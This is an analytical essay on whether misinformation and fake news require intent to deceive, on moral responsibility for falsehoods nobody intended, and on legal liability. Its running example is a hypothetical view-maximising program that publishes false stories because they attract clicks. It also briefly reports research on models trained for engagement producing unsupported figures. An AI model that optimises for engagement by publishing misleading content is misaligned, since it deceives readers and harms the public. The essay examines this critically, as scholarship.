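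Croce and Piazza's definition is awkward to apply to a program. A program without a mind doesn't care about truth or think that the evidence supports anything, but the same is true of a printing press. The definition also requires someone to assert or imply the story. If the company asserts whatever its program publishes, the relevant attitude is the company's, and a company that never looks at the stories could well be indifferent to their truth. If nobody asserts or implies them, they are not fake news under this definition, even if they fool many people.

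### Definitions that leave insincerity out

Pepp and colleagues define fake news as the broad spread of stories that were not produced by standard journalistic practices, but that the people spreading them treat as if they were. Those practices include verifying information, putting it in context and being open about sources. How broad the spread must be depends on who would care about the story, so fifty readers might be enough for an item about small-town politics. Someone can treat a story as journalism without believing it, for example by citing it in a political argument just because it helps their side.

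Pepp and colleagues use Benjamin Franklin to illustrate how little the originator's intentions matter. Franklin forged a supplement to a Boston newspaper with an invented report about bags of colonists' scalps meant for the British, and the British press picked it up. He probably meant to mislead people, but they think the result would still have been fake news if he had printed the supplement for his own amusement and someone else had mistaken it for a real newspaper and sent it abroad.

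A referee pointed out a strange consequence of Pepp and colleagues' definition. Suppose an algorithm could work out what was happening in remote places from data about the surrounding areas, more accurately than reporters can. If people widely treated its reports as news, these accurate reports would be fake news under the definition. Pepp and colleagues accept this. They argue that journalism offers readers more than reliability, because it relies heavily on testimony, records and pictures, and discloses them, so readers can see *why* they should believe a story. The algorithm fills gaps by applying general laws, and its readers would be wrong to think they had that kind of support.

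This is a real problem, but "fake" seems the wrong word for it. People who relied on the algorithm would end up with more accurate beliefs than people who relied on newspapers, and a label saying where the reports came from would correct their only mistake. A definition that covers these reports can't serve as a definition of misinformation, however well it works for fake news.

Grundmann (2020), in *Fake News: The Case for a Purely Consumer-Oriented Explication*, defines fake news without reference to the producer's attitude. He defines it as news that people produce or select in general ways that dispose it to give a significant number of its intended consumers a significant amount of false belief. This disposition must be robust and hold under normal conditions at the time of publication.

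One of Grundmann's cases is very close to engagement optimisation. In it, web browsers' algorithms filter stories and, as an unexpected by-product, users receive mostly false ones, which their writers intended as fiction or satire. Nobody involved has bad intentions. When Grundmann described the case to an audience of more than 100 people, over 60% called it fake news, though he treats the figure as purely anecdotal.

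True stories can also be fake news on this definition. Suppose newspapers report murders and rapes by refugees because readers want to know about such crimes. Readers remember these vivid cases and conclude that refugees commit most murders and rapes. Every report is accurate and nobody means to mislead, but the selection leaves readers with a false belief. A feed that ranked accurate stories by clicks could easily have the same effect.

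Without an intent requirement, it is hard to decide what a definition should exclude. Grundmann considers evidence that the news in general misleads people, because journalists prefer bad and dramatic events and readers then conclude that the world is getting worse. His definition would then make most news fake. He replies that being fake is a matter of degree and that ordinary news is only slightly fake. This gives up the sharp line between fake news and other news, which is much of what people want from the term. Losing that line is less of a problem for misinformation, because beliefs can be more or less inaccurate.

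Grundmann's definition of fake news requires a "general" way of misleading, whereas the argument about engagement optimisation needs misleading content to outperform accurate content only sometimes. If a program published nine accurate stories for every misleading one, the misleading story would be misinformation in the broad sense, but it might not be fake news by Grundmann's definition.

#### Science journalism as a test case

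Oswald (2024), in *Fake news & bad science journalism*, asks why people worry about fake news, but doesn't offer a definition. The literature suggests that fake news gives people faulty beliefs about politically important matters, distracts public debate from real issues and erodes trust. Oswald argues that bad science journalism has the same effects, although few people accuse science journalists of insincerity.

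The main example is a 2023 study that recorded ultrasonic sounds from tobacco and tomato plants that were short of water or had been cut. The researchers tentatively suggested that the sounds came from air bubbles collapsing inside the plants. News outlets published headlines such as "This Is What It Sounds Like When Plants Scream", and many of the articles mentioned the bubbles only halfway through or near the end. Readers could easily conclude that scientists had found evidence of plants feeling pain, and might even use that conclusion to dismiss concerns about animal welfare.

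Journalists have a reason to exaggerate because their employers compete for attention. But Oswald cites research in which journalists consistently treat telling the truth as one of their main obligations and often resent the deadlines and editorial interference that make this harder. The same dangers can therefore arise when journalists are sincere, and Oswald concludes that theories of fake news should leave out insincerity.

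One objection to dropping the intent requirement is that most bad journalism might then count as fake news. Oswald accepts this as a possible drawback, but notes that some kinds of journalism, such as sports reporting, may have too little political importance to count. The science headlines show that insincerity isn't necessary for the harm, but they don't show that it makes no difference when it is present.

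### Five cases compared

Suppose five stories about Eastmere's water spread widely and people treat them all as news.

- A seller of bottled water invents a report of poisoned children, to frighten people into buying.
- A resident misreads a laboratory document and sincerely reports that there is arsenic in the water.
- A website owner invents a cholera outbreak for the advertising money and doesn't care whether anyone believes it.
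- The view-maximising program writes a false report that the water is radioactive.
- A newspaper prints "Tests find lead above legal limit in Eastmere tap water" above a carefully researched article, and the editor doesn't notice what the headline implies.

The table shows which of these would be fake news under each definition. Most verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and those for the program are based on the assumption that it has no intentions of its own.

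| Account | Seller's lie | Resident's rumour | Owner's fabrication | Program's report | Newspaper's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rini | Yes | No | Only if the owner needs some believers | No | No |
| Pritchard | Yes | No | Yes, because he thinks the owner must want believers | No | No |
| Croce and Piazza | Yes | No | Yes | Only if someone asserts it | No |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
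| Grundmann | Yes | Only if the resident's methods are generally unreliable | Yes | Only if the program regularly misleads | Only if the paper's headlines regularly mislead |
| Oswald | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

All five stories are misinformation in the broad sense, but the seller's lie is the only one that all of the accounts clearly include. Definitions of fake news are most likely to miss the newspaper's headline. This matters because a true story can mislead a huge audience, as the *Chicago Tribune* report about the doctor probably did.

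### The case for requiring intent

Requiring intent limits the accusation of spreading disinformation to people who deserve it. Saying that someone spreads disinformation criticises them as well as the content, and most people think worse of a liar than of someone who was fooled. Grundmann leaves motives out of his own definition of "fake news", but he accepts that they might be highly important if the term had a political function, because people want to sanction those who lie to the public.

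This is a good reason to find out about intent before blaming anyone, but a weaker reason to build intent into a definition of misleading content. People can also deserve blame without intending to deceive. A company that ignored repeated complaints about its false headlines would deserve blame, for example, but a definition that required intent would exclude those headlines.

The condition also protects people who make honest mistakes. In October 2019 the French newspaper *Le Parisien* reported that police in Glasgow had arrested Xavier Dupont de Ligonnès, the main suspect in the murder of his family. A DNA test showed they had the wrong man. Ferrari and Lauwaert use the case to illustrate a definition under which an honest error isn't fake news. Calling the newspaper a source of fake news would be unfair, and journalists who feared the label might hold back urgent stories that turned out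 to be true.

But the protection is unreliable. Oswald describes a science journalist who knows that her simplified report is misleading but thinks lay readers couldn't follow a more accurate one. A simple definition counts her as a deceiver because she intends her readers to believe something untrue, although she aims to inform them. To avoid this, Oswald counts only people who aim to leave their audience with fewer true beliefs. That would exclude the journalist, but arguably also a site owner who wants readers to believe a false story only because it pays.

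The argument with the highest stakes is about censorship. In *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, Coady (2019) argues that the term "fake news" has no fixed meaning and that its function is to restrict public speech in the interests of the powerful. If so, a wider definition of misinformation could give officials more speech to restrict.

Even well-intentioned people also often disagree about what counts as misleading. Ferrari and Lauwaert give the example of a 2021 European Commission tweet with the hashtag "VaccinesWork", whose chart showed that EU countries with more COVID-19 vaccinations had fewer deaths. The figures were correct, and clinical trials had shown that vaccines work. But the less vaccinated countries, such as Romania and Bulgaria, were also poorer and less able to provide emergency care, so the chart couldn't show how much of the difference was due to vaccines. A strict official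 might call the tweet misleading, while a lenient one would consider it a basically correct public health message.

An intent condition limits censorship only if officials judge intent fairly. A government that wants to silence a critic can claim that the critic is lying, which is hard to disprove. The response to content labelled misinformation probably matters more than whether the definition requires intent. In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (Heuer, 2025), deletion was the most controversial remedy among misinformation experts, whereas more than two in three supported media literacy, education, and helping people to find information about claims and their sources. A broad definition is much less dangerous if it leads to a link to the laboratory's report rather than deletion.

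### The case against requiring intent

Researchers can rarely observe intent. *Defining "Disinformation"* (2019), a review by the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, reports that academics have gravitated towards the usual distinction between misinformation and disinformation, but suggests that it may be best to speak of the two together because intent is hard to determine.

Even fairly good guesses about intent would produce many false accusations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 misleading posts, 300 of which were posted to deceive, and can judge intent correctly 80% of the time. The researcher will correctly label 240 of those 300 posts "disinformation", but will also give that label to 140 of the other 700. More than a third of the 380 posts labelled "disinformation" will be mislabelled.

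If misinformation required proof of intent, researchers would be unable to say how much of it there was, because nobody can investigate the intent behind millions of posts. Intent may still be important even though it is hard to establish. In a single case, a court can spend months on the question, and an internal email or a pattern of behaviour may settle it.

False content misleads readers whatever the person sharing it intended. Weatherall and O'Connor argue that a meme with false claims about race and intelligence is equally harmful whether it comes from a white supremacist who believes it, a foreign government that wants to divide people, or someone who only wants to make money from engagement. Intentions also change as content spreads. One person might claim that sunspots are the main cause of climate change, knowing this is false, and the next person might believe the claim and repeat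 it. On the usual definitions, the claim changes from disinformation to misinformation when the second person shares it, so the label describes an act of sharing rather than a text.

Oswald challenges anyone who wants the definition to require insincerity to identify a significant difference between the effects of sincere and insincere news on public life. One possible difference is how the producer responds to being corrected. A sincere resident who learns that there is no arsenic in the water has a reason to delete the post, while the seller of bottled water has a reason to invent a better story. Knowing which of them wrote the post therefore helps to predict whether a correction will be enough to stop them.

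An optimiser behaves more like the seller in this respect. Showing that its report of radioactive water is false won't stop the program from publishing such reports unless they also get fewer views. This doesn't show that the program intends to deceive anyone. To predict the effect of a correction, it helps to know whether the process that produced the claim responds to the truth, and intent to deceive is only one reason it might not.

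Finally, a definition that requires intent may not cover content written by a program. If the program has no intentions and nobody at the company thought about deception, a false report would not qualify as misinformation, even if it frightened a whole town. A defender of the intent condition could accept this and call such reports malfunctions, as when a faulty fire alarm empties a building. That would be reasonable for an occasional error, but it poorly describes a program that publishes false reports *because* they get more views, since that program is working as designed.

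### Options in between

A definition of misinformation can include a condition about the producer without requiring intent. Pepp and colleagues consider amending their rivals' definitions to cover originators who intend to produce misleading stories or ought to know that they will. The "ought to know" standard covers careless companies as well as dishonest ones. It is also easier to apply than a test of intent, because an investigator can compare a company's checks with those a careful company would have made, without working out what anyone was thinking.

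Pepp and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't mention the producer's state of mind, partly because the amendment fits tabloids better than lone posters. The amended definition has another disadvantage. Suppose two companies publish the same false headline, one after thorough tests and the other after none. Only the second company's headline would be misinformation, although readers of both would believe the same falsehood. Readers would have to investigate the company to find out whether its headline was misinformation.

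A better solution is to describe the content and the conduct separately. "Misinformation" would then apply to anything false or misleading. A second description would cover what the people involved intended, knew or ought to have known, and it could be "unknown". The table applies this to some of the Eastmere stories.

| Story | Content | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's report of poisoned children | False | Intended to deceive |
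| Resident's report of arsenic | False | Sincere, though perhaps careless |
| Program's report of radioactive water | False | Company did no checks; nobody intended to deceive |
| Newspaper's headline about lead | True but misleading | Editor overlooked the implication |
| Anonymous post that the reservoir is empty | False | Unknown |

This keeps most of what people want from an intent condition. Readers can use the last column to decide whom to blame and the middle one to measure how much misleading content people see. "Disinformation" can remain the word for misinformation that someone made or spread to deceive.

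The public may still hear the broad term as an accusation. That is more likely with "fake news", because "fake" can suggest that somebody faked it. Grundmann replies that things can be deceptive without anyone intending it, as the symptoms of an illness can. Symptoms can indeed be deceptive, but people don't usually call them fake. The case for an intent condition is therefore stronger for "fake news" than for "misinformation", which needn't suggest a culprit.

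### How official bodies define the terms

Governments and international organisations mostly use the two-word split, but they draw the line in different places.

| Source | Misinformation | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's handbook on journalism and disinformation (2018) | Misleading information that people create or spread without manipulative or malicious intent | Deliberate attempts to confuse or manipulate people with dishonest information |
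| British government (2018) | Inadvertent sharing of false information | Deliberate creation and sharing of false or manipulated information in order to deceive, whether to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain |
| European Commission's Democracy Action Plan (2020) | False or misleading content that people share without harmful intent | False or misleading content that people spread in order to deceive *or* for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm |
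| Australia's misinformation bill (2024) | Content that is reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive, and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm | The same, with grounds to suspect an intention to deceive, or with inauthentic behaviour |

The difference between the British and European definitions matters a great deal for engagement optimisation. The British definition requires an intention to deceive, with financial gain as a possible motive, while the Commission's allows economic gain as an alternative to that intention. Read literally, the Commission's definition makes the cholera story disinformation even if the website owner didn't care whether anyone believed it. It might also cover the view-maximising program's false stories, since the company spreads them to sell a product.

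Taken that far, however, the definition would also cover an honest mistake in any newspaper that people pay for. The Commission had said in 2018 that disinformation doesn't include reporting errors. To keep that exception, the definition would presumably have to require some connection between the falsehood and the gain, for example that the company profits *because* the story is false. It doesn't state this requirement explicitly.

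Australia's bill relied on harm instead of intent to limit what counted as misinformation. It also exempted satire, professional news content and reasonable dissemination for academic, artistic, scientific or religious purposes. It would have placed duties on digital platforms, not on the people who posted. The exemption for news would have excluded the newspaper's headline about lead, but the program's report of radioactive water could have counted as misinformation if it was likely to cause serious harm. Opponents saw the bill as a threat to free speech, and the government withdrew it in November 2024 because it couldn't get enough votes in the Senate. The bill's failure suggests that a harm threshold and exemptions may not be enough to calm fears of censorship when a broad definition comes with legal duties.

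### What researchers mean by the terms

In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) surveyed 150 academics who study the subject. The experts defined misinformation as false and misleading information, but disagreed about the importance of intent and about exactly what the term covers. The form of the question probably affected the answers, because respondents had to select one definition from a list that included "false and misleading information" and "false information spread unintentionally". Someone who thought misinformation was usually but not always unintentional could reasonably have hesitated between the two.

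Agreement among the experts would not have settled how governments should use the word. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* reports that nearly all participants in a survey by Harvard researchers identified with the political left. R Street, a right-leaning American think tank, wants a broader range of scholars to help define the terms before anyone legislates. This is reasonable, because a definition that one side expects to be used against it won't reassure people who fear censorship.

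Without an agreed definition, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from research that is clear about what it measured. For example, El and Zou call their models' unsupported figures "disinformation". Readers who know UNESCO's definition would assume that one of the models had learned to manipulate people deliberately, which the experiment didn't test.

Other definitions would create other misunderstandings. Under the Commission's definition, the word might suggest that someone had spread the posts for gain or to deceive, but their only audience was simulated readers. Under Fallis's, it would mean that the posts had the function of misleading, which the experiment doesn't establish either. "Posts with unsupported figures" would have been less striking, but it would not have suggested a finding about lying.

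## Moral responsibility for misinformation nobody intended

Suppose the view-maximising program publishes a false report that Eastmere's water is radioactive, and residents panic. Causing a harm, deserving blame for it and having a duty to prevent or repair it are different things. A resident who checked the report as well as anyone could and then shared it helped cause the panic but may not deserve blame. The town's water company did nothing to cause the panic, but it has the test results and probably ought to publish them. The company that runs the program caused the panic, and it may owe residents a correction whether or not it deserves blame.

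### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve blame for what a learning program does. The usual source for this argument is Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which discusses machines such as robots and lifts. In outline:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
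2. A program that learns while it operates changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Nobody else has that control either.

Therefore nobody is responsible for what the program does in such a case, even if it harms someone.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may have built the system properly and even proved that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible. But a program that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this one.

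The view-maximising program resembles the lift in that no programmer told it to write about radiation. But the lift made an error by its own measure, so further learning should correct it. A false report that attracts many views is a success by the program's measure, so further learning will produce more like it. Learning by trial and error might excuse the first false report, but it doesn't excuse leaving the program to produce more.

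Matthias also argues that society can't do without learning machines, because tasks such as medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complex for simpler machines. That need makes it easier to accept that nobody is at fault for their errors, but this is much harder to accept when a program writes stories to promote a product.

### Replies to the argument

Even if nobody controlled the particular report, people chose views as the measure, connected the program to a public website and decided that nobody would read its stories first. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". For misinformation it is arguably the main point, because people usually object to running such a program at all.

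Another footnote sets aside statistical predictions, on the grounds that knowing how most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a given lift will work. But a company can predict roughly how many misleading stories its program will publish in a week without knowing which stories they will be. If the program publishes 1,000 stories a week and each has a 2% chance of being misleading, the company should expect about 20 misleading ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of none is about two in a billion. The company can therefore decide whether 20 a week is acceptable.

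Negligence doesn't require foresight of the particular harm either. Someone who leaves a ladder against a school wall is careless without knowing which child will climb it. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that critics of the idea of a responsibility gap make a similar point about self-driving cars. They say some crashes are accidents, and in others the company could have tested more or the driver could have paid more attention. The human driver in the 2018 self-driving car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, though many philosophers had seen a responsibility gap in the case.

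A company might test its program thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still publish a false report that no reasonable test would have predicted. In that case nobody deserves blame, as with many ordinary accidents.

The company might nevertheless owe its readers an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required. The driver owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death, but he can avoid blame by showing that he took due care.

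Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For a publisher that has misled its readers, the next best thing is presumably to correct the story and show the correction to the people who read it. Not everyone would call this responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect badly on the driver's judgement. But Eastmere's residents need the correction whether or not Shoemaker is right.

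### Responsibility for generated text

Blaming the program would also close the gap if a program could deserve blame. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that people can judge a language model's output by moral standards, but that the model is not an appropriate subject of moral responsibility.

Löhr thinks this causes a special problem for chatbots. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday takes on a commitment, and owes the friend an apology or an excuse if the bank is closed. A chatbot's false statement seems to create the same commitment, but the chatbot can't answer for it. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a stand-in for its owner doesn't solve the problem. Either chatbots don't really make statements, or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

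This problem seems smaller for news-like stories than for conversation. Readers of an unsigned newspaper article expect the newspaper to stand behind it. They could reasonably expect the same of a company that publishes a program's stories under its own name.

People who use language models to write can also be responsible for what they publish. In a study described by the University of Oxford (2023), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and John Danaher say that users can't take full credit for a model's good output, but that it seems right to hold them responsible for generating misinformation or checking carelessly. Users control the checking even when the model does the writing, so this difference may be less unfair than it looks.

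*The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that the moral gap has no agreed solution. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) takes the more modest view that these systems can make it unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, but don't eliminate that responsibility. Dividing it in a particular case requires looking at what each party knew and could have done.

### The view-maximising program, link by link

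The table does this for the report of radioactive water, assuming it spreads through a social network. No human wrote the story, so there is no separate content creator.

| Party | What it could know | What it could change | Cost of a precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | That the reward ignores accuracy, and what the program writes in tests | The reward, the permitted topics and the checks before publication | Some working time and probably some views |
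| Company | Which stories do best, and what readers complain about | Whether the program runs and whether anyone reads its stories first | Reviewers' wages and some views |
| Program | Perhaps only words and view counts | Its stories, but only in ways that raise views | None that it could weigh against harm to readers |
| Social network | How fast the story is spreading and how many users report it | How many people see it | Reviewers' wages, and delays to some accurate stories |
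| Sharer | What the story says and whether other outlets report it | Whether to pass it on | A minute or two |

The designer and the company have the most control, and their precautions needn't be expensive. If a reviewer takes five minutes to check a story, checking all 1,000 stories would take 83 hours a week, or the work of about two people. Checking only the 50 that are gaining views fastest, which a program that counts views can already identify, would take just over four hours. Some readers would see a false story before the reviewer did, but the company could limit each story's audience until someone had checked it.

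Losing views is a weaker excuse for allowing misinformation than having to pay reviewers. In the invented headline example, training still raised the average click rate slightly when false headlines were penalised. If people clicked on the false headline because they believed it, most of the clicks the company would lose are ones it had won by misleading them.

### How warnings change the verdict

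A designer who learns of one false story should correct it, but has little reason yet to think that the program favours false stories. Suppose the designer initially gives that possibility a probability of 5%. If the program does favour them, one in ten of its popular stories will be false, and if it doesn't, ordinary errors will make one in a hundred false. The designer then checks 20 popular stories chosen at random. Finding one false story should raise the probability only to about 8%. Finding three is 198 times as likely if the program favours false stories:

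$$\frac{0.1^3 \times 0.9^{17}}{0.01^3 \times 0.99^{17}} \approx 198.$$

The probability should then rise to about 91%, and a designer who changed nothing could no longer claim to be surprised by the next false story.

Complaints are harder to interpret than a random sample because readers notice some errors and miss others. A hundred justified complaints about a thousand stories would suggest a serious fault, but a hundred about a million might reflect ordinary error. Even so, each justified complaint is a reason for the company to correct that story.

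A company that knows its program regularly promotes falsehoods, and leaves it unchanged without a good reason, is at least reckless, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, Facebook's researchers warned internally about reshared posts. After that, the company could no longer say it was unaware that its program might promote falsehoods, though the warnings don't show that it wanted users to believe them.

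Published research also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. The programmers in Pepp and colleagues' thought experiment never considered deception, which might have been a reasonable oversight before anyone had discussed the danger. By late 2026, seven years after the thought experiment and a year after El and Zou's results, a professional who builds such a program without considering that danger is probably negligent. El and Zou's two models responded differently to training, so designers have a reason to test their own programs but can't predict from that experiment what they will find. It is also fairer to expect a large company with a research department to know about such work than to expect it of someone building a website at home.

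A company might avoid testing so that it can keep saying it didn't know. Ignorance should therefore excuse only those who made a reasonable effort to find out.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each may have had too little knowledge or control to deserve much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is older than AI, but complicated systems make it worse. They make it harder to work out who was responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that everyone involved with a language model, from engineers to platform owners, can point to its complexity to minimise their own share of the responsibility.

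Sharing the work of checking can even increase the number of errors. Suppose three reviewers read every story, and each independently catches 80% of the false ones. Only 0.8% of false stories get past all three. If each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 40%, then 21.6% get through. That is more than the 20% a single reviewer would miss at the original rate, and each of the three can truthfully say that two colleagues missed the same stories.

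*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of a group. The view-maximising program fits this account well, because its designer, the company's managers and any reviewers each had some control. Kiener similarly describes an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are answerable for the same harm, and thinks the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them in practice.

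A company can make it easier to assign responsibility for misinformation by deciding before launch who will receive complaints and who can stop the program. If it doesn't, the managers who failed to decide are to blame for that, even if nobody can trace a particular false story to one employee.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the company. Buddeberg (2026) discusses shared responsibility for the use of AI, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young held that people whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust arrangement share a duty to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. By this reasoning, advertisers who pay for views may have a duty to ask what kind of stories their money supports. But people easily neglect a duty they share with everyone else, so it makes sense to expect the most from those with the most power to change things.

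### Social networks as publishers

Pepp and colleagues argue that social networks have become, "structurally speaking at least, the publishers of fake news". Spreading a story widely used to require printing presses, delivery vans and shops. Publishers controlled much of this infrastructure, and people could hold them to account for what they printed. Now a story can spread because users share it with their followers, who share it again, using infrastructure that the networks control.

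One objection is that ranking a story isn't the same as writing it. A network that puts the radiation report at the top of someone's feed hasn't claimed that the water is radioactive, any more than a newsagent who puts a newspaper in the window has endorsed its front page. Perhaps no one who works at the network even knows that the report exists.

This is a good reason not to call the network a liar. But a newspaper that prints a reader's letter is responsible for choosing to print it, even if it disagrees with every word. A network also chooses which posts to show, although it does so through a general rule instead of reading each post. It is therefore more like a newspaper that prints whichever letters seem likely to please its readers, without opening them. The editor of such a newspaper would certainly be responsible for that policy, though not for each letter's claims in the way an author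 would be.

Not knowing what a post says is also a better excuse early in its spread than later. A network can't check every post, but it can see when one is reaching millions of people. Pepp and colleagues suggest considering greater scrutiny of widespread stories that look like real news, which they think would have little effect on individuals' free speech. They don't want to subject networks wholesale to the laws on libel and truth in advertising that apply to traditional publishers.

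The objection doesn't apply when the network's own program writes the text, as Grok did for X's trending topics, because the network is then both the publisher and the nearest thing to an author.

### People who share from habit

Pepp and colleagues argue that sharing a story isn't the same as asserting it either. They compare it to pointing at something and saying "this", because people also share articles for the picture or the writing style without vouching for their truth. Rini partly disagrees. She thinks it is still unsettled whether sharing counts as testimony, and wants people to settle it in a way that makes sharers more accountable. But even if sharing is only pointing, sharers can be careless. Someone who points a lost driver towards a collapsed bridge has said nothing false, but should have checked the road if there was reason to doubt it.

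Some people may share posts with very little thought. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments reward users for sharing until it becomes automatic. They showed Facebook users true and false headlines and asked which they would share. The 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false headlines shared. Habitual sharers also shared more true headlines, so this is partly because they shared more of everything.

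The claim that habit makes people much worse at telling true from false is less secure. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025), from a project that checks psychology papers, found serious faults in the second of the four studies. One question in the measure of habit was worded wrongly, and the "weak" sharers in the main comparison had a habit score below the scale's minimum. When the project recalculated the effect, the most habitual sharers made the right choice only about 3.6 percentage points less often than the least habitual. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the faults are and say they have replicated the results many times.

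The fourth study, in which the project found fewer problems, bears more directly on what platforms could do. Participants made 80 practice decisions, and one group earned points for sharing true headlines and for not sharing false ones. Afterwards, without any rewards, this group shared 66% of true headlines and 24% of false ones, compared with 40% and 24% in a group that had never received rewards. Ceylan and colleagues emphasise that rewarding accuracy improved what people shared without reducing how much they shared. But both groups shared the same proportion of false headlines, so the improvement came entirely from sharing more true ones. A platform that copied this might make misinformation a smaller proportion of what its users share without reducing the amount.

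Participants in every group of that study said that sharing accurate information was highly important to them. People can therefore spread falsehoods without wanting to mislead anyone, even while caring about accuracy. Habit is only a partial excuse, because someone who has already misled friends this way has a reason to slow down. But a platform that rewards the habit shares responsibility, and it can change the rewards for everyone at once.

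### A market in fake news

Arguments about individual blame may leave out what is wrong with the whole arrangement. Fritts and Cabrera, in *Fake News and Epistemic Vice*, argue that there is a market in fake news and that this market is harmful in itself. Advertisers pay the creators of fake news for visitors, while social media users give the platforms their personal data in exchange for the service.

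Fritts and Cabrera apply the philosopher Debra Satz's account of "noxious" markets. A market can be noxious because it does great harm to participants or to society, because participants have very little knowledge or control, or because it exploits people's vulnerability. Fritts and Cabrera think the market in fake news is noxious in all these ways. One of their examples of harm is the man who took a rifle into the Pizzagate restaurant in December 2016 to rescue children who weren't there.

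They also argue that better reasoning wouldn't protect readers. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether the Pope has endorsed Donald Trump, but thinks a certain website's report of it would be right nine times out of ten. After reading that report, the reader should be 90% confident that the Pope has endorsed him. The reader has reasoned correctly but was wrong to trust the website. People who distrust established newspapers may have no easy way to discover that mistake, so it would often be unfair to blame them for believing or sharing the story.

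Fritts and Cabrera conclude that there is a moral reason to restrict the market, though other considerations could outweigh it. They favour making platforms potentially liable for harm from the fake news they host. They assume that fake news is intentionally false by definition, but say their argument doesn't depend on this. That seems right, because a false report from the view-maximising program could do the same harm, and readers could misplace the same trust in it.

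The case for restriction is weaker than the case that the market does harm. It depends on milder remedies failing, and Fritts and Cabrera cite Facebook's abandoned warning flags, which the company feared could entrench false beliefs. But corrective notes on X have since reduced engagement with the posts that carry them, so not every milder remedy fails. There is also probably no separate market in fake news to restrict. The company behind the view-maximising program is buying attention for its product, and would pay just as readily for an accurate story that brought in as many views.

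## Legal liability when intent is absent

Legal rules on false claims differ in the state of mind they require. Some apply only to people who knew that a claim was false, some to people who were careless, and some to anyone who published it. Many rules also treat a company that wrote a text differently from one that only stored or recommended it. A company can deserve blame for a false report even if it broke no law. A court can also order a company to remove a false report without blaming anyone.

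A lot of misinformation is legal. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. The false report that Eastmere's water is radioactive names nobody who could sue for defamation, except perhaps the water company.

### Offences that require knowledge

Section 179 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) is one of the most demanding rules. A person commits the offence only if they send a message containing information they know to be false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. The offence came into force on 31 January 2024. *New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023* (Antoniou, 2024) describes internet trolls as one of its targets.

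This offence requires the sender to intend harm as well as deception. A website owner who invents a cholera outbreak for the advertising money knows the story is false, but may not intend to distress anyone. The programmers of the view-maximising program have neither the knowledge nor the intent. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that a company can also commit the offence, but presumably someone senior in it would need the required knowledge and intent.

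In August 2024, a court jailed a man for three months under section 179 after he falsely claimed in a TikTok livestream that rioters in Derby were chasing him. Such prosecutions are fairly rare. According to Crown Prosecution Service figures reported by the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, 292 people faced charges under the new communications offences, with 23 prosecutions for false communications.

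Section 180 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts recognised news publishers, even if they lie. A website that publishes computer-generated stories without anyone reading them first would probably not qualify, because the Act defines such a publisher as having editorial control, a standards code and a complaints procedure, among other things.

### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone knew a story was false. The person suing generally has to show that the publisher owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them harm of a kind the law compensates.

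The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

Checking all of the view-maximising program's stories would take 83 hours a week and cost about $2,500 at $30 an hour. If one story a week falsely accuses somebody, and the average loss to that person is $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a week. Reviewers who catch 80% of such stories would prevent $40,000 of it. A company that didn't check would therefore fail the test by a wide margin.

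People who merely believed a false story usually fail the first requirement, however careless the publisher was. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose what to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts, partly because such a duty might discourage publishers from spreading ideas. An Eastmere resident who bought bottled water would probably have even less chance in an American court.

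### American defamation law and AI

A person or company that is the subject of a false story has a stronger legal claim than its readers do, because defamation law protects against false statements that damage reputation. In the United States, the level of fault claimants must prove depends on who they are.

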